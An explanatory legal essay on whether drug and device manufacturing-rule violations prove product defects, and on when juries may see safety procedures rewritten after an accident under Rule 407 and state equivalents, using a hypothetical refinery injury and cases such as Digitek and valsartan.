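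Her complaint should claim that the maker breached its duty to manufacture this wire carefully, a duty that state law imposed long before 1976. It should cite the rule on controlling production and connect FDA's criticism to the place where her wire broke. That would probably be enough under Bausch and Bass. In the Eighth Circuit, she could add that her case involves one injured person and one broken wire, and immediately ask for the approval papers. If she knew only that the wire had broken, a judge would probably dismiss her claim, as in Funk.

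In discovery she obtains the specification and the production records for her batch, which show welds at 300 degrees. The maker may reply that FDA had approved a lower temperature by the time it made her wire, so she must check every supplement to the approval. If the 400-degree requirement still applied, she can show a violation. State law then determines how the violation affects her negligence claim.

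The patient must still prove that the cooler weld caused the break. The maker might blame the surgeon, as Medtronic did when it wrote to doctors that poor surgical technique might be causing its wires to fail. It could also argue that some properly made wires break. Suppose that 2 in every 100 wires welded at 400 degrees break within five years, compared with 3 in every 100 welded at 300. The lower temperature then accounts for only one in three breaks among the cooler-welded wires, which is short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not." If 5 in 100 of those wires broke, it would account for three in five, which would meet the standard. At the rate of 3 in 100, she would need evidence from her own wire, such as a metallurgist's finding that the metal had never fully fused and that a weld at the approved temperature would have held.

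## Do broken drug manufacturing rules prove that a medicine was defective?

A broken manufacturing rule does not by itself prove that a medicine was defective. Patients have usually swallowed the tablet that allegedly harmed them, so it can't be tested the way a fractured defibrillator wire can after a surgeon removes it. They therefore try to prove what was in the tablet from the factory's records. Those records help, but courts usually also want evidence about the drug itself.

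In most states, a drug maker is strictly liable, however careful it was, for manufacturing defects, meaning departures from the product's intended design. Even a maker with a well-run factory is liable if it sells one double-strength tablet that harms someone. But if a badly run factory makes only sound tablets, there is no defect to sue over, even though federal law treats the whole batch as adulterated.

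### What federal law still blocks

Congress never enacted an express preemption clause for prescription drugs, as it did for medical devices. The Supreme Court relied partly on that difference in Wyeth v. Levine (2009), when it let a musician sue over the label of an anti-nausea drug. She had lost part of her arm after being injected with the drug. Unlike the patient with the broken wire, a patient who sues over a badly made medicine therefore does not have to match every allegation to a federal requirement.

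Some implied limits remain, because state law cannot require what federal law forbids. A generic drug must have the same active ingredient and label as the brand-name version, and its maker cannot unilaterally change either. The Supreme Court therefore barred claims over generic makers' warnings in PLIVA v. Mensing (2011) and over their designs in Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett (2013). Neither decision protects a maker that contaminates its own product. *Valsartan Lawsuit* (2026), from Tavrn, a company that sells medical-record retrieval to law firms, points out that federal law does not require a generic manufacturer to put a carcinogen in its pills. As with devices, Buckman bars claims that a maker defrauded FDA.

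### Twenty thick tablets

The leading case on whether a faulty manufacturing process proves that a drug was defective concerned Digitek, a brand of the heart drug digoxin. The range between a dose of digoxin too small to work and one that can kill is narrow. On 30 November 2007, a worker packaging a batch at Actavis Totowa, the manufacturer, noticed two double-thick tablets. The crew stopped the line, searched several buckets and found a third, then restarted and found two more. In January, employees unpacked the whole batch of almost 4.8 million tablets, inspected it by eye and removed another 15. The company then tested a random sample of 1,330 tablets, found nothing wrong and released the batch.

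FDA inspectors learned about the batch that spring. The agency considered a visual search inadequate under CGMP, and in April 2008 Actavis agreed to recall all unexpired Digitek batches, about 680 million tablets. FDA later said that harm to patients was "very unlikely". Lawyers still filed more than 1,000 federal suits. A settlement programme in September 2010 covered those suits and more than 2,100 other claims, though two families opted out.

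The plaintiffs offered evidence that between 1990 and 2008 FDA had issued the factory 26 Form 483s (lists of problems an inspector observed) and six warning letters, and that there had been four recalls. Their manufacturing expert, David Bliesner, described 27 years of CGMP failures and concluded that adulterated Digitek must have reached the market. Chief Judge Goodwin (2011), in *In Re Digitek Products Liability Litigation*, took the expert's testimony as true and still ruled for the defendants without a trial.

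He reasoned that "adulterated" describes whether the factory complied with the rules, and that poor lighting or an upside-down label could break those rules without affecting any dose. FDA also acts as a precaution, on less proof of harm than a civil plaintiff needs. Only three of the regulatory documents the families considered important mentioned Digitek. The evidence about the tablets mostly favoured Actavis. FDA had tested seven samples from the recalled batches, independent laboratories had tested 11 of the batches, and all the results were normal. A double-thick tablet would have jammed one distributor's blister-pack machine, and digoxin poisoning had not risen nationally.

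Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If 20 more thick tablets had remained in the batch, a random sample of 1,330 would have had only about a 1 in 180 chance of including any of them. Goodwin also wrote that nobody had ever found a double-thick Digitek tablet outside the plant, although he had earlier described one that a pharmacist returned in 2004. So a double-thick tablet could leave the plant, though a pharmacist might notice it.

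The families' main problem was that neither family, nor any of the thousands of other plaintiffs, had produced a defective tablet, even though some plaintiffs still had plenty of unused pills. The family of Daniel McCornack, who died in March 2008, had six of his tablets tested, and all six were normal. They left at least 90 others untested.

The medical evidence did not prove a defect either. McCornack's blood contained 3.6 nanograms of digoxin per millilitre, above the therapeutic maximum of 2.0, but the coroner had taken the sample more than three days after death. Digoxin moves from the tissues into the blood after death, and the family's own toxicologist thought the level had probably been much lower when McCornack died. In the other case, Mrs Vega had severe heart failure, and both readings taken while she was alive were a normal 1.2. Goodwin excluded the doctors' opinions that digoxin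 had killed the two patients, and he treated this as a second, independent reason to end both cases. He thought the families' reasoning was circular because it used speculation about a defect and speculation about causation to prove each other.

The ruling leaves room for CGMP evidence in a case with stronger evidence that the medicine was defective. A leftover tablet with twice the normal dose would have been stronger evidence, as would a toxic blood level in a living patient with no other explanation. The factory's record could then have helped a jury understand how a defective tablet reached the patient.

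### A carcinogen in the active ingredient

Plaintiffs in the valsartan litigation knew that something was wrong with the drug, a generic medicine for high blood pressure. By 2012 Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical (ZHP), a Chinese producer of the drug's active ingredient, had adopted a new process to increase yield and lower costs. The process used a new solvent system that helped to form NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. In June 2018 a customer complained about an unexplained peak in test results, and FDA announced recalls the following month.

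In its warning letter, FDA said ZHP had approved the change without adequately assessing whether it might create such impurities. This was much like skipping a management-of-change review at a refinery. The violation was far more closely linked to the defect than in Digitek's case, because the step that ZHP had failed to assess was the one that contaminated the drug. In *MTD Opinion 2*, a January 2021 ruling that took the complaint's allegations as true, Judge Kugler recorded NDMA levels of 15,180 to 16,300 nanograms, roughly 160 to 170 times FDA's interim limit of 96 nanograms a day.

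Even so, the first injury case ended before trial. The plaintiff sued over the death of a man named Roberts, who had developed liver cancer, and tests apparently showed far too much NDMA in his remaining pills. In November 2025, Chief Judge Renée Bumb excluded the only expert who linked his cancer to the drug. Alexander (2025), a post on a defence lawyers' blog, explains that the expert could not say how much NDMA from valsartan causes this kind of cancer and had not reliably ruled out Roberts's other risk factors. The plaintiff conceded that the case could not continue without the expert.

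Dose mattered because the average increase in risk was small. Two studies of valsartan users had found a statistically significant increase in liver cancer, but Alexander's figures imply that users developed it only about 12% and 16% more often than other people. At those rates, contamination would account for between 11% and 14% of users' liver cancers. As with the defibrillator welds, the risk would have to more than double for statistics alone to prove causation. People who took the worst batches for years may have faced a much greater risk than the average, but an expert must then show how the risk rises with the dose, which Roberts's expert could not do.

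Other valsartan patients may do better, because the court refused in 2022 to exclude the experts who testified that NDMA in valsartan can, in general, cause cancer. Plaintiffs suing over NDMA in the heartburn drug Zantac have had less success. In July 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had admitted their experts, according to Winston's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony* (2025). The next four valsartan injury cases, listed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Order Establishing Amended Case Management Schedule for Wave 2 Bellwether Cases* (2025), are all against ZHP. No jury had reached a verdict as of mid-June 2026, Tavrn reported, and more than 1,400 cases had been open in May. JPML's *Pending MDL Dockets By MDL Number* (2026), dated 1 July, still listed the litigation.

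### When the injury identifies the product

Causation is much easier to prove when a contaminant leaves a recognisable trace. In 2012 doctors injected thousands of patients with a steroid from the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 cases of fungal meningitis or other infections among these patients, and 64 deaths, in 20 states.

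Investigators traced the injections to three lots and found the same rare fungus, Exserohilum rostratum, in patients and in unopened vials. Meningitis from that fungus is so unusual that a patient injected from one of those lots hardly needed statistics to show the source of the infection. Liver cancer looks the same whatever caused it, so a patient with that disease has more need of statistics.

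The pharmacy's records helped explain the contamination. FDA's inspectors reported that the company's own monitoring had repeatedly found mould and bacteria in its clean rooms that year, and that they found no record that it had investigated. The company went bankrupt, and a fund of about $200 million for victims and other creditors replaced most of the litigation against it, so no court had to decide how much the records proved. The case is also an imperfect CGMP precedent because federal law exempted pharmacies from CGMP when they prepared medicines for individual patients, and the company could therefore dispute which rules applied to it. In the criminal trials, prosecutors relied heavily on pharmacy standards for sterile products.

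### Is an adulterated product worth nothing?

Buyers who never became ill can avoid the medical dispute by claiming that they paid for something worthless. The leading decision for this theory is *Debernardis v. IQ Formulations*, a case about dietary supplements. According to Harrison (2020), an industry lawyer, the supplements were adulterated because nobody had sent FDA a required notice about a new ingredient. Judge Pryor (2019), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, held that two buyers had plausibly alleged a financial loss. Congress had banned the sale of adulterated supplements to protect people from products it considered insufficiently safe, and the court accepted that a supplement nobody may lawfully sell has no value.

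The ruling was narrower than that sentence suggests, because it decided only that the buyers had standing, meaning an injury real enough for a federal court to hear their case. Venable's *Is This What You Bargained For* (2019) points out that the court assumed, without deciding, that the supplement was adulterated, and that Judge Sutton added a caveat in a separate opinion. The Eleventh Circuit (2020) refused to extend the theory to a buyer of Cheerios who was worried about traces of the weedkiller glyphosate but had not alleged that her own boxes contained any.

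Kugler relied on Pryor's decision when he let patients and insurers sue over valsartan. He accepted their theory that the drug was worthless, partly because that loss was the easiest to calculate, and their theory that they had lost money by paying for a replacement. He rejected a third theory, that contaminated valsartan was merely worth less than clean valsartan, because the plaintiffs had offered no way to calculate the difference.

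The manufacturers reasonably pointed out that the pills still lowered blood pressure and that FDA had told patients to keep taking them because stopping was dangerous. Kugler answered that a buyer can lose money on a product that works. That is true, but it doesn't justify a full refund. A ban on selling a drug shows what a seller could lawfully charge for it, but is much weaker evidence of how much the drug helped a patient who had already taken it.

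If courts applied the theory to every CGMP violation, even buyers of perfect tablets made in a badly lit room could demand a refund. Pryor's reasoning only weakly supports that claim, because Congress banned the supplements over doubts about their contents, whereas bad lighting may not affect a tablet. Valsartan is closer to the supplement case because the contaminant was in the drug. But Kugler also cited a 2019 Pennsylvania decision, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association v. GlaxoSmithKline, in which insurers had standing because they believed they were paying for drugs that complied with CGMP.

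CGMP evidence became more important as the valsartan case continued. In February 2023 Kugler certified classes of consumers, insurers and some patients seeking medical monitoring, according to HarrisMartin's *Valsartan MDL Judge Certifies Economic Loss, Third Party Payor and Medical Monitoring* (2023). Evidence of a plant's compliance suits a class action because it is the same for everyone who bought the plant's drugs. Kugler (2023), in *In re Valsartan Losartan & Irbesartan Prods. Liab. Litig*, considered a defence expert's opinion on whether ZHP had complied with CGMP, but only to the extent that it relied on ZHP's documents. He barred a plaintiffs' expert from calling the drugs "adulterated", presumably because that is a legal conclusion. Bexis attacked the ruling as a "club" to force settlements of claims the plaintiffs could not prove.

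By March 2024 the insurers were also relying on what the manufacturers had told buyers. Kugler found a genuine dispute over whether listing a drug as valsartan in FDA's register of approved drugs (the Orange Book) amounted to a promise about its purity or quality. Statements on labels and websites that the drugs were FDA-approved or met official drug standards raised similar questions. Claims based on such promises can help buyers who cannot prove a defect. If a company promises that it followed certain manufacturing rules, breaking those rules also breaks the promise, even if the pill is sound, although the buyer must still prove a loss.

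Bumb made that loss harder to prove in April 2025, when she held that the insurers were not entitled to a full refund as a matter of law and barred their damages expert (Mealey's, *Valsartan MDL Judge Says Full Refund Not Required, Expert On Damages Excluded*, 2025). Tavrn interprets the decision as limiting their damages to the drop in the drug's value. If so, they would need to value a contaminated pill that no one could lawfully sell, which is close to the calculation they had failed to offer in 2021.

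The settlements so far are small for such a widely used medicine. In February 2026 the court gave preliminary approval to deals worth about $15.3 million. Hetero, an Indian manufacturer, would pay about $11.4 million over valsartan, and two other companies would pay the rest over related drugs. The class notice from Sartan Medication Settlement (2026) states that the court has not decided whether Hetero did anything wrong, and that injury and monitoring claims are not included. Tavrn reported no settlement with ZHP, Teva or Torrent as of June.

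Appeals courts were still disagreeing about similar claims in 2026. The Second Circuit revived a suit over heavy metals in baby food because the buyers had sufficiently alleged a financial loss, as Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter* (2026) reports. In July the Eighth Circuit decertified a class of gun owners because a defect must show itself before an owner can sue, according to Covington's *Inside Class Actions*. The same month, the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind the valsartan court, overturned the certification of a class of insurers suing over the diabetes drug Avandia. The remaining valsartan defendants will probably cite that ruling. But the Avandia insurers alleged that the maker had misrepresented the drug's heart risks, so their case depended partly on why doctors had prescribed it. The valsartan insurers can argue that contamination reduced a pill's value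 regardless of why doctors prescribed it.

### What the factory's records can prove

CGMP records are usually most useful for proving notice. A Form 483 or a warning letter shows that the company had heard about a problem by a certain date. An inspector's longer narrative report is weaker evidence of notice because, according to Goodwin, FDA does not typically send it to the manufacturer. The record must also concern the problem at issue in the case. A letter about cleaning equipment would not have put Actavis on notice that its presses were making thick tablets.

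A patient can often prove breach by comparing the firm's written procedure with its batch record, the step-by-step account of how workers made that batch. The comparison is better evidence than a Form 483, which records an inspector's opinion rather than FDA's official position.

Proving a defect usually requires evidence about the particular batch, such as a failed purity test that the company explained away. CGMP can also help supply this evidence, because 21 CFR 211.170 requires drug makers to keep reserve samples of each batch, generally until a year after it expires, and a patient's lawyer can ask to test them. Testing would be valuable in a case like valsartan, where a chemical reaction contaminated whole batches, but it would have been nearly useless for Digitek, because a reserve sample would almost certainly have missed 20 bad tablets among 4.8 million. General evidence of poor manufacturing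 is similarly more persuasive when the fault would have affected every tablet.

Factory records are weakest as evidence of causation. They can connect a patient to a batch and show how much of a contaminant it contained, but a doctor or toxicologist must explain what that amount did to the patient. Proof that a company hid something does not show this either. In May 2024, the special master in the valsartan litigation sanctioned ZHP for withholding documents and failing to produce its president for questioning. Under the order, jurors may infer that the company knew about the contamination and tried to prevent its disclosure. That inference could be very damaging at trial, but it would not have helped Roberts's expert establish how much NDMA causes liver cancer.

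Manufacturing violations can also matter for punitive damages, which in most states require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. A missed test seldom shows that, but a falsified record might. At the New England Compounding Center, for example, prosecutors proved that staff had filled in cleaning logs for work they had not done. Compliance with the FDA's manufacturing rules (CGMP) can also decide whether punitive damages are available at all. Ohio generally bars them against the maker of an FDA-approved drug, but only if the company made and labelled the drug, in relevant and material respects, as the approval required.

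## Can a jury see a safety procedure that was rewritten after the accident?

A jury usually can't see the rewritten procedure if the plaintiff wants to use it to prove that the company was careless. Suppose the refinery's procedure told mechanics to open a drain valve on the pump casing but not to check that the liquid had come out. Residue blocked the valve, so the casing was still full when the contractor's mechanic opened it and burned an arm. Six weeks later the refinery added a step requiring a second worker to confirm that the casing is empty. Most American courts would not let the mechanic's lawyer show jurors the new version to prove carelessness, because the added step is a subsequent remedial measure, a change made after an injury that would have made that injury less likely. Courts are more willing to admit the investigation report that led to the change.

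The question matters most when the old procedure was inadequate. If the crew ignored a good procedure, the mechanic can rely on the version in force on the day of the accident, and no rule about later changes excludes that version.

### What Rule 407 excludes and what it permits

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of safety measures taken after an accident when it is offered to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. A judge may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as impeachment (contradicting a witness). A judge may also admit it to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of a precaution, but only if the other side disputes the point.

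The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair is not really an admission of fault, because a firm may also make one after a pure accident or after the victim's own mistake. Here the committee quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". But it thought this reason too weak to justify the rule alone, since a repair can still suggest fault. It relied mainly on the second reason, the policy of not discouraging people from making things safer.

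The committee's list of protected measures includes "changes in company rules", so the rule covers a rewritten procedure. A reminder to follow an existing procedure can also be a protected measure. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of an evidence treatise, gives the example of a Union Pacific memorandum, written months after an accident, that told employees to enforce a policy against leaving railcars within 250 feet of a crossing.

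Judge Kaplan (2024), a federal judge in New York, applied the rule to a rewritten document in *In re Customs and Tax Administration of the Kingdom of Denmark (SKAT)*, a suit by Denmark's tax authority over allegedly fraudulent refund claims. In 2016, after discovering fraud, the authority had tightened its written guidelines on the proof that applicants must supply. The defendants wanted to show jurors the new guidelines as evidence that the authority could have written clearer ones earlier. Kaplan excluded them because the authority conceded that it could have, which left no dispute about feasibility, and he quoted the Second Circuit's remark that feasibility is "not an open sesame". He also refused to admit the guidelines for impeachment, because the defendants had not identified any testimony they wanted to contradict.

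The refinery would give up little by making the same concession. It would admit that it could have added the second worker before the accident, and argue that reasonable care did not require one. It would lose this protection if a manager testified that a second worker would have made the job more dangerous. In Anderson v. Malloy (1983), which Harvard Wiki's *The Aluminum Gear Box* summarises, the defendants had installed door chains and peepholes after an attack, but testified that such devices would have given people a false sense of security. The Eighth Circuit held that this testimony disputed feasibility, which includes whether a precaution would work, and that the plaintiff could rebut it with evidence of the later installation.

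When a contractor's worker sues a plant, control is often in dispute because the plant may argue that the contractor was in charge of the job. In Lee v. E.I. DuPont de Nemours (2001), a Fifth Circuit case published by the case-law site Hall Approved, the plaintiffs pointed to DuPont's actions after a fall to show that it had controlled the work all along. DuPont, they said, had led the investigation and changed the procedures for assembling and dismantling a scaffold. The court noted that Mississippi generally allows later measures as evidence of control. If a refinery blames its contractor for the blocked valve, the jury may therefore see the refinery's new procedure.

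### Is a correction voluntary if the law requires one?

Rule 407 makes most sense for a firm that is free to do nothing. A shopkeeper might not add a handrail to the stairs for fear that it will be taken as an admission of fault. A refinery doesn't have that choice after a serious incident, because PSM requires it to investigate and respond. CGMP requires the same of a drug maker with a failed batch.

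The mechanic could therefore argue that the refinery had to correct the problem anyway, so it didn't need the encouragement of having the correction hidden from jurors. But PSM did not require the refinery to add a second worker. The refinery could have fitted a larger valve, flushed the casing with water, or retrained its mechanics and left the procedure unchanged. A firm might well choose a barely sufficient correction over a thorough one if its lawyers warned that jurors would see it, so the policy behind Rule 407 still applies to the choice of correction.

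The refinery could also cite the Fifth Circuit's remark in Delek's case that an employer may decline a recommendation. The more freedom the regulation leaves an employer, the more voluntary the employer's revision looks. OSHA reads the employer's duty more strictly, which would help the mechanic somewhat, but even under that reading the firm chooses the wording of its procedure. A court should probably treat an ordinary revision after a PSM or CGMP investigation as voluntary and exclude it.

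FDA's warning letters raise the same problem. FDA may demand that a factory control contamination, and the factory then proposes its own cleaning method. FDA also does not order a change to a medical device merely by approving one that the maker proposed.

### Changes that an agency orders

Some courts admit evidence of a change if a government agency forced the firm to make it. They often cite the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Herndon v. Seven Bar Flying Service, Inc.* (1983), which is weaker support than its reputation suggests.

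On 26 February 1975 a student pilot, Thomas O'Donnell, and his instructor, Charles Herndon, died when their Piper Aztec dived into the ground near Albuquerque. Their families blamed a switch on the pilot's wheel that adjusted the angle of the nose, arguing that its spring had made the switch stick. Piper had already told owners to change the switch in a 1971 bulletin. After the crash, in November 1976, it issued a second bulletin telling them to shorten the springs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then ordered owners to make that modification within 100 flight hours.

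The trial judge let the jury see Piper's second bulletin but kept out the FAA's orders because he feared that jurors would take them as an official finding that the aircraft was unsafe. He relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if its risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The jury put 80% of the fault on Piper. On appeal, Judge Doyle found no error in admitting the bulletin.

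The case is famous for one sentence in his opinion, which states that if "a superior authority requires" a repair, the policy of encouraging voluntary repairs has no force. But the Tenth Circuit's main position was that Rule 407 did not apply to strict liability claims at all, and the 1997 amendment rejected that position by adding product defects to the rule's text. The jury in Herndon's case had never seen the compulsory orders. In a suit against the drug company Searle that Syfert reproduces, a later court called the sentence dicta, a remark that the decision did not depend on. The court still relied on the reasoning because the federal government had required Searle to change its warnings.

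The Eighth Circuit stated the exception more directly in O'Dell v. Hercules (1990). According to the treatise section *§ 13.06. Required Remedial Measures*, the court recognised an exception for action "mandated by superior governmental authority", because excluding such evidence would not necessarily encourage anyone to make repairs. The treatise adds that a judge may still exclude the change under Rule 403, because an agency's order is doubtful evidence that the firm admitted fault.

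The dissent in Cetient's *Diane Buchanna, Appellee, v. Diehl Machine, Inc., Appellant* recounts that the Eighth Circuit later cited O'Dell for a different point, that Rule 407 does not cover changes made by someone outside the lawsuit. That rule is better supported. In Pau v. Yosemite Park & Curry Co. (1991), the National Park Service had put up warning signs after a fatal bicycle accident, and the Ninth Circuit let the jury hear about them in a suit against the company that had rented out the bicycle. Admitting the signs could not discourage the Park Service from making such changes, because nobody was using them to hold it liable. If the mechanic sues only the refinery, the same reasoning would allow the contractor's revised procedure into evidence.

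Courts have good reasons to keep the exception for ordered changes narrow. Rule 407 applies "when measures are taken" and does not require that they be voluntary. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, contrasts literal readings of the rule with readings based on its policy, and the exception depends on a policy reading. Kaplan read the text literally when he applied the rule to a plaintiff's measures, and he quoted an older warning against creating new exceptions too quickly.

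Admitting ordered changes as evidence could still discourage firms from improving their procedures. An employer can contest an OSHA citation, and would have another reason to do so if accepting the correction gave a plaintiff new evidence. A firm that suspects an order is coming might rush to make a smaller change first so that it could call the change voluntary. An order also often identifies a problem without specifying the new procedure. If the firm writes a better procedure than the minimum the agency would have accepted, the extra improvement is voluntary and deserves the same protection as any other voluntary change.

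If a general duty to correct problems counted as an agency order, nearly every revision at a PSM plant would fall under the exception, and Rule 407 would hardly protect those plants. The exception is therefore easiest to defend when the agency dictated the specific change, such as a particular warning or valve. Law Journal Newsletters (2005) described the exception as one of several ways plaintiffs were getting later measures before juries.

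### The report behind the revision

Most federal courts distinguish an investigation after an accident from the repairs that follow it. In Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron (1986), the Tenth Circuit allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer ran after a crash. The First Circuit took the same approach in Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous (1992). It cited its own earlier decision upholding the use of a product test as evidence, even though the maker had used the results to plan a voluntary recall.

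A federal judge in Massachusetts applied the First Circuit's rule in 2000, in a case about an explosion involving an industrial press. In the opinion, also on Hall Approved, the judge allowed evidence of an investigator's report and any findings by the technicians who later worked on the press, but not of their repairs.

The text of the rule supports this distinction. It covers measures that would have made the injury less likely if taken earlier, and nobody can investigate an accident before it happens. An Oregon court used essentially that argument in Ensign v. Marion County (1996). In the Chicago Flood litigation of 1995, a federal judge held that the rule does not bar a party's own analysis of events, even if repairs follow. The defence firm Goldberg Segalla (2021) collected both rulings, among others.

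Some courts disagree and exclude the results of a defendant's investigation too. The Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) records that the state's highest court did so in Martel v. Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (1988). A report on a worker's injury in Boston might therefore be admissible in federal court but not in state court. Federal courts don't all agree either. In Maddox v. City of Los Angeles (1986), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an internal police investigation and disciplinary proceedings that followed an officer's use of a choke hold.

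The Massachusetts position has some logic, since a firm usually has to investigate before it can repair anything, and fear of a damaging report could discourage both. That concern is weaker under PSM, because a refinery must investigate whether or not it expects a lawsuit, so the First Circuit's approach suits required investigations well. A judge could still remove from the report any recommendation that would reveal the later revision. The mechanic needs the finding that residue blocked the valve much more than the investigators' opinion about what to do next.

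Other rules of evidence still apply to the report. In *Cameron v. Otto Bock Orthopedic Industry, Inc* (1994), a case about an artificial limb, jurors saw reports of failures from before the accident because they showed what the maker had known. The trial judge excluded reports of later failures as irrelevant, hearsay and unduly prejudicial, and the First Circuit agreed. Privilege may protect a report that lawyers commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit, but a refinery would struggle to claim it for a report that PSM required anyway.

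### How state rules differ

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of precautions taken after an accident to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*, 2025). The section does not mention product defects, and the California Supreme Court gave that omission considerable weight in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974).

Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. He blamed an aluminium gear box that he said had cracked from metal fatigue. Three years later the manufacturer switched to malleable iron, and the trial judge let jurors hear about the change. They awarded Ault $700,000. Justice Mosk upheld the verdict, holding that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. He also thought it unrealistic that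 a company making tens of thousands of vehicles would keep a dangerous part, and risk many more lawsuits, just to avoid creating evidence for a single case.

Justice Clark, dissenting, answered that car makers change hundreds of things every year, often to cut costs or improve sales, and that jurors who learned of a single change might treat it as a confession. His concern about how persuasive such evidence can be is fair. Mosk's argument about incentives is also broader than his holding. A large refinery has as much reason as a car maker to prevent the next accident, yet section 1151 protects it because the mechanic's claim is for negligence. California courts still apply the section in negligence cases, as in *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC* (2014), where it covered a shopping centre's decision to hire a security guard after an armed robbery.

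For a patient who sues over a badly made drug, the difference between the courts could matter a great deal. If the factory rewrote its cleaning procedure after the injury, Rule 407 would keep the revision out as proof of a defect in federal court, but a California state court might admit it under Ault. Other states have smaller exceptions:

- New York allows a later design change as evidence of a manufacturing defect, under the New York State courts' *4.19. Subsequent Remedial Measures*.
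- Texas admits a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser that its product is defective, under the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*. A recall letter could qualify.
- Massachusetts allows later measures to show that a defendant knew of the danger at the time of the accident. The judge must, if asked, tell jurors not to treat them as an admission of fault.

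### A stronger shield for passenger railways

Rule 407 does not stop the mechanic's lawyer from obtaining the revised procedure in discovery, and it does not protect hazard analyses the refinery wrote before the accident. Federal law protects some railways much more fully.

Passenger railways must write and run a system safety program, which includes analyzing their hazards and stating how they will reduce them. Under a Federal Railroad Administration rule, 49 CFR 270.105, information compiled solely to plan, carry out or evaluate the program is exempt from discovery and inadmissible in damages suits over injury, death or property damage. The protection covers material compiled after 14 August 2017 and overrides state disclosure laws. The rule had the same wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), and the agency described a July 2025 rule on the program as administrative. In *System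 Safety Program and Risk Reduction Program* (2020), the agency gave essentially the same protection to a companion program for other railways.

Because of the word "solely," a hazard analysis loses protection to the extent that the railway also uses it for another purpose. The rule also excludes information that another law requires the railway to compile, and the government can still use protected material in civil or criminal enforcement. The rule covers the company's own analysis, unlike the bar on using the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions in damages suits, which applies to a government agency's work.

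The shield may also undermine the law Congress passed after the Minot derailment to let people sue railways that violate their own plans. Section 270.105 lists "plans" among the protected information, so a passenger injured because a railway ignored its system safety plan may have a claim that federal law permits but be unable to show the jury the plan. Canadian Pacific's track procedures would not raise this problem, because a separate federal rule required them.

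Before adopting the shield, Congress called for a study of whether such protection served the public interest, including the legal rights of injured people, according to slides by the Federal Railroad Administration (2018). PSM and CGMP contain no comparable protection.

### From January to September at the refinery

Suppose the mechanic sues the refinery for negligence in a federal court that follows the First Circuit's rule on investigation reports. The refinery concedes that it controlled the pump and could have added the check earlier.

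| Date in 2025 | What happened | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | After a blocked drain valve causes a close call at another pump, the refinery adds a second-worker check to that pump's procedure only | Admissible to show that the refinery knew of the danger; Rule 407 does not cover changes made before the injury |
| 3 March | The mechanic opens the full casing and suffers the burn | The procedure in force that day is admissible |
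| 28 March | Investigators report that residue had blocked the valve and that the procedure required no check; they recommend adding one | The findings are admissible; the judge may remove the recommendation |
| 14 April | The refinery adds the second-worker check to this pump's procedure | Inadmissible to prove negligence |
| 15 September | The refinery adds a pressure gauge reading to the procedure because an uncontested OSHA citation specified that correction | Rule 407 may not bar it in courts that accept the superior-authority exception, but the judge could exclude it under Rule 403 |

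The January revision is the mechanic's best document because it contains the same precaution as the April revision and shows that the refinery knew about blocked valves before anyone was burned. The judge could still exclude it under Rule 403 if the two pumps were too different. In Raymond v. Raymond Corp. (1991), which Lexplug's *Raymond v. Raymond Corp* summarises, the First Circuit upheld a Rule 403 exclusion of evidence about a design change made before the accident.

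The April ruling depends on what the refinery's witnesses say. If the operations manager tells jurors that a second worker would only have put two people in danger instead of one, the mechanic's lawyer can ask why the refinery now requires a second worker. Testimony that the old procedure was reasonable would not normally open the door to that question, because nearly every defendant says so, and allowing the question each time would leave the rule with almost no effect.

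Whether the jury can see the September change depends on what OSHA required. If the citation only told the refinery to correct an inadequate procedure, and the refinery chose the gauge itself, the judge should treat the change like the one in April. Even if OSHA specified the gauge, the refinery can argue that the order shows what an inspector thought in September, not what a careful refinery would have done in March.

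## Does using a firm's plan against it lead to weaker plans?

Using a firm's plan against it probably weakens plans to some extent, but the main studies of mandatory planning do not measure how much. Rule 407 does not cover the procedure and hazard analysis that the refinery wrote before the accident. If the mechanic's lawyer can read both to a jury, the refinery's lawyers have a reason to want them shorter and vaguer.

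### What a cautious lawyer might advise

Suppose the engineers want the pump procedure to require mechanics to flush the casing twice, although one flush would satisfy OSHA. The refinery's lawyer might warn that if a crew skips the second flush, an injured worker could show the jury that the refinery didn't follow its own procedure, and OSHA might cite the refinery for the same reason. "Flush as necessary" would be much harder to violate, but it would also be less useful to a mechanic who has never opened that pump.

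Hazard analyses raise a similar problem. An engineer who writes that a blocked drain could kill someone helps colleagues decide what to fix first, but also gives a future plaintiff evidence for punitive damages. The refinery's lawyer might prefer a milder phrase or a conversation that leaves no record. It would be worse if the refinery stopped looking for such problems, because then even its own engineers would not know about them.

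In their 2003 article on management-based regulation, Coglianese and Lazer used a numerical example to show how enforcement can discourage planning. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to save $1 million. The exercise is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the exercise will reveal a precaution that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The firm would now lose $100,000 on average, so it would rather not plan. Coglianese and Lazer were discussing regulators, but the prospect of a damages award could have the same effect.

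### Why firms still write plans

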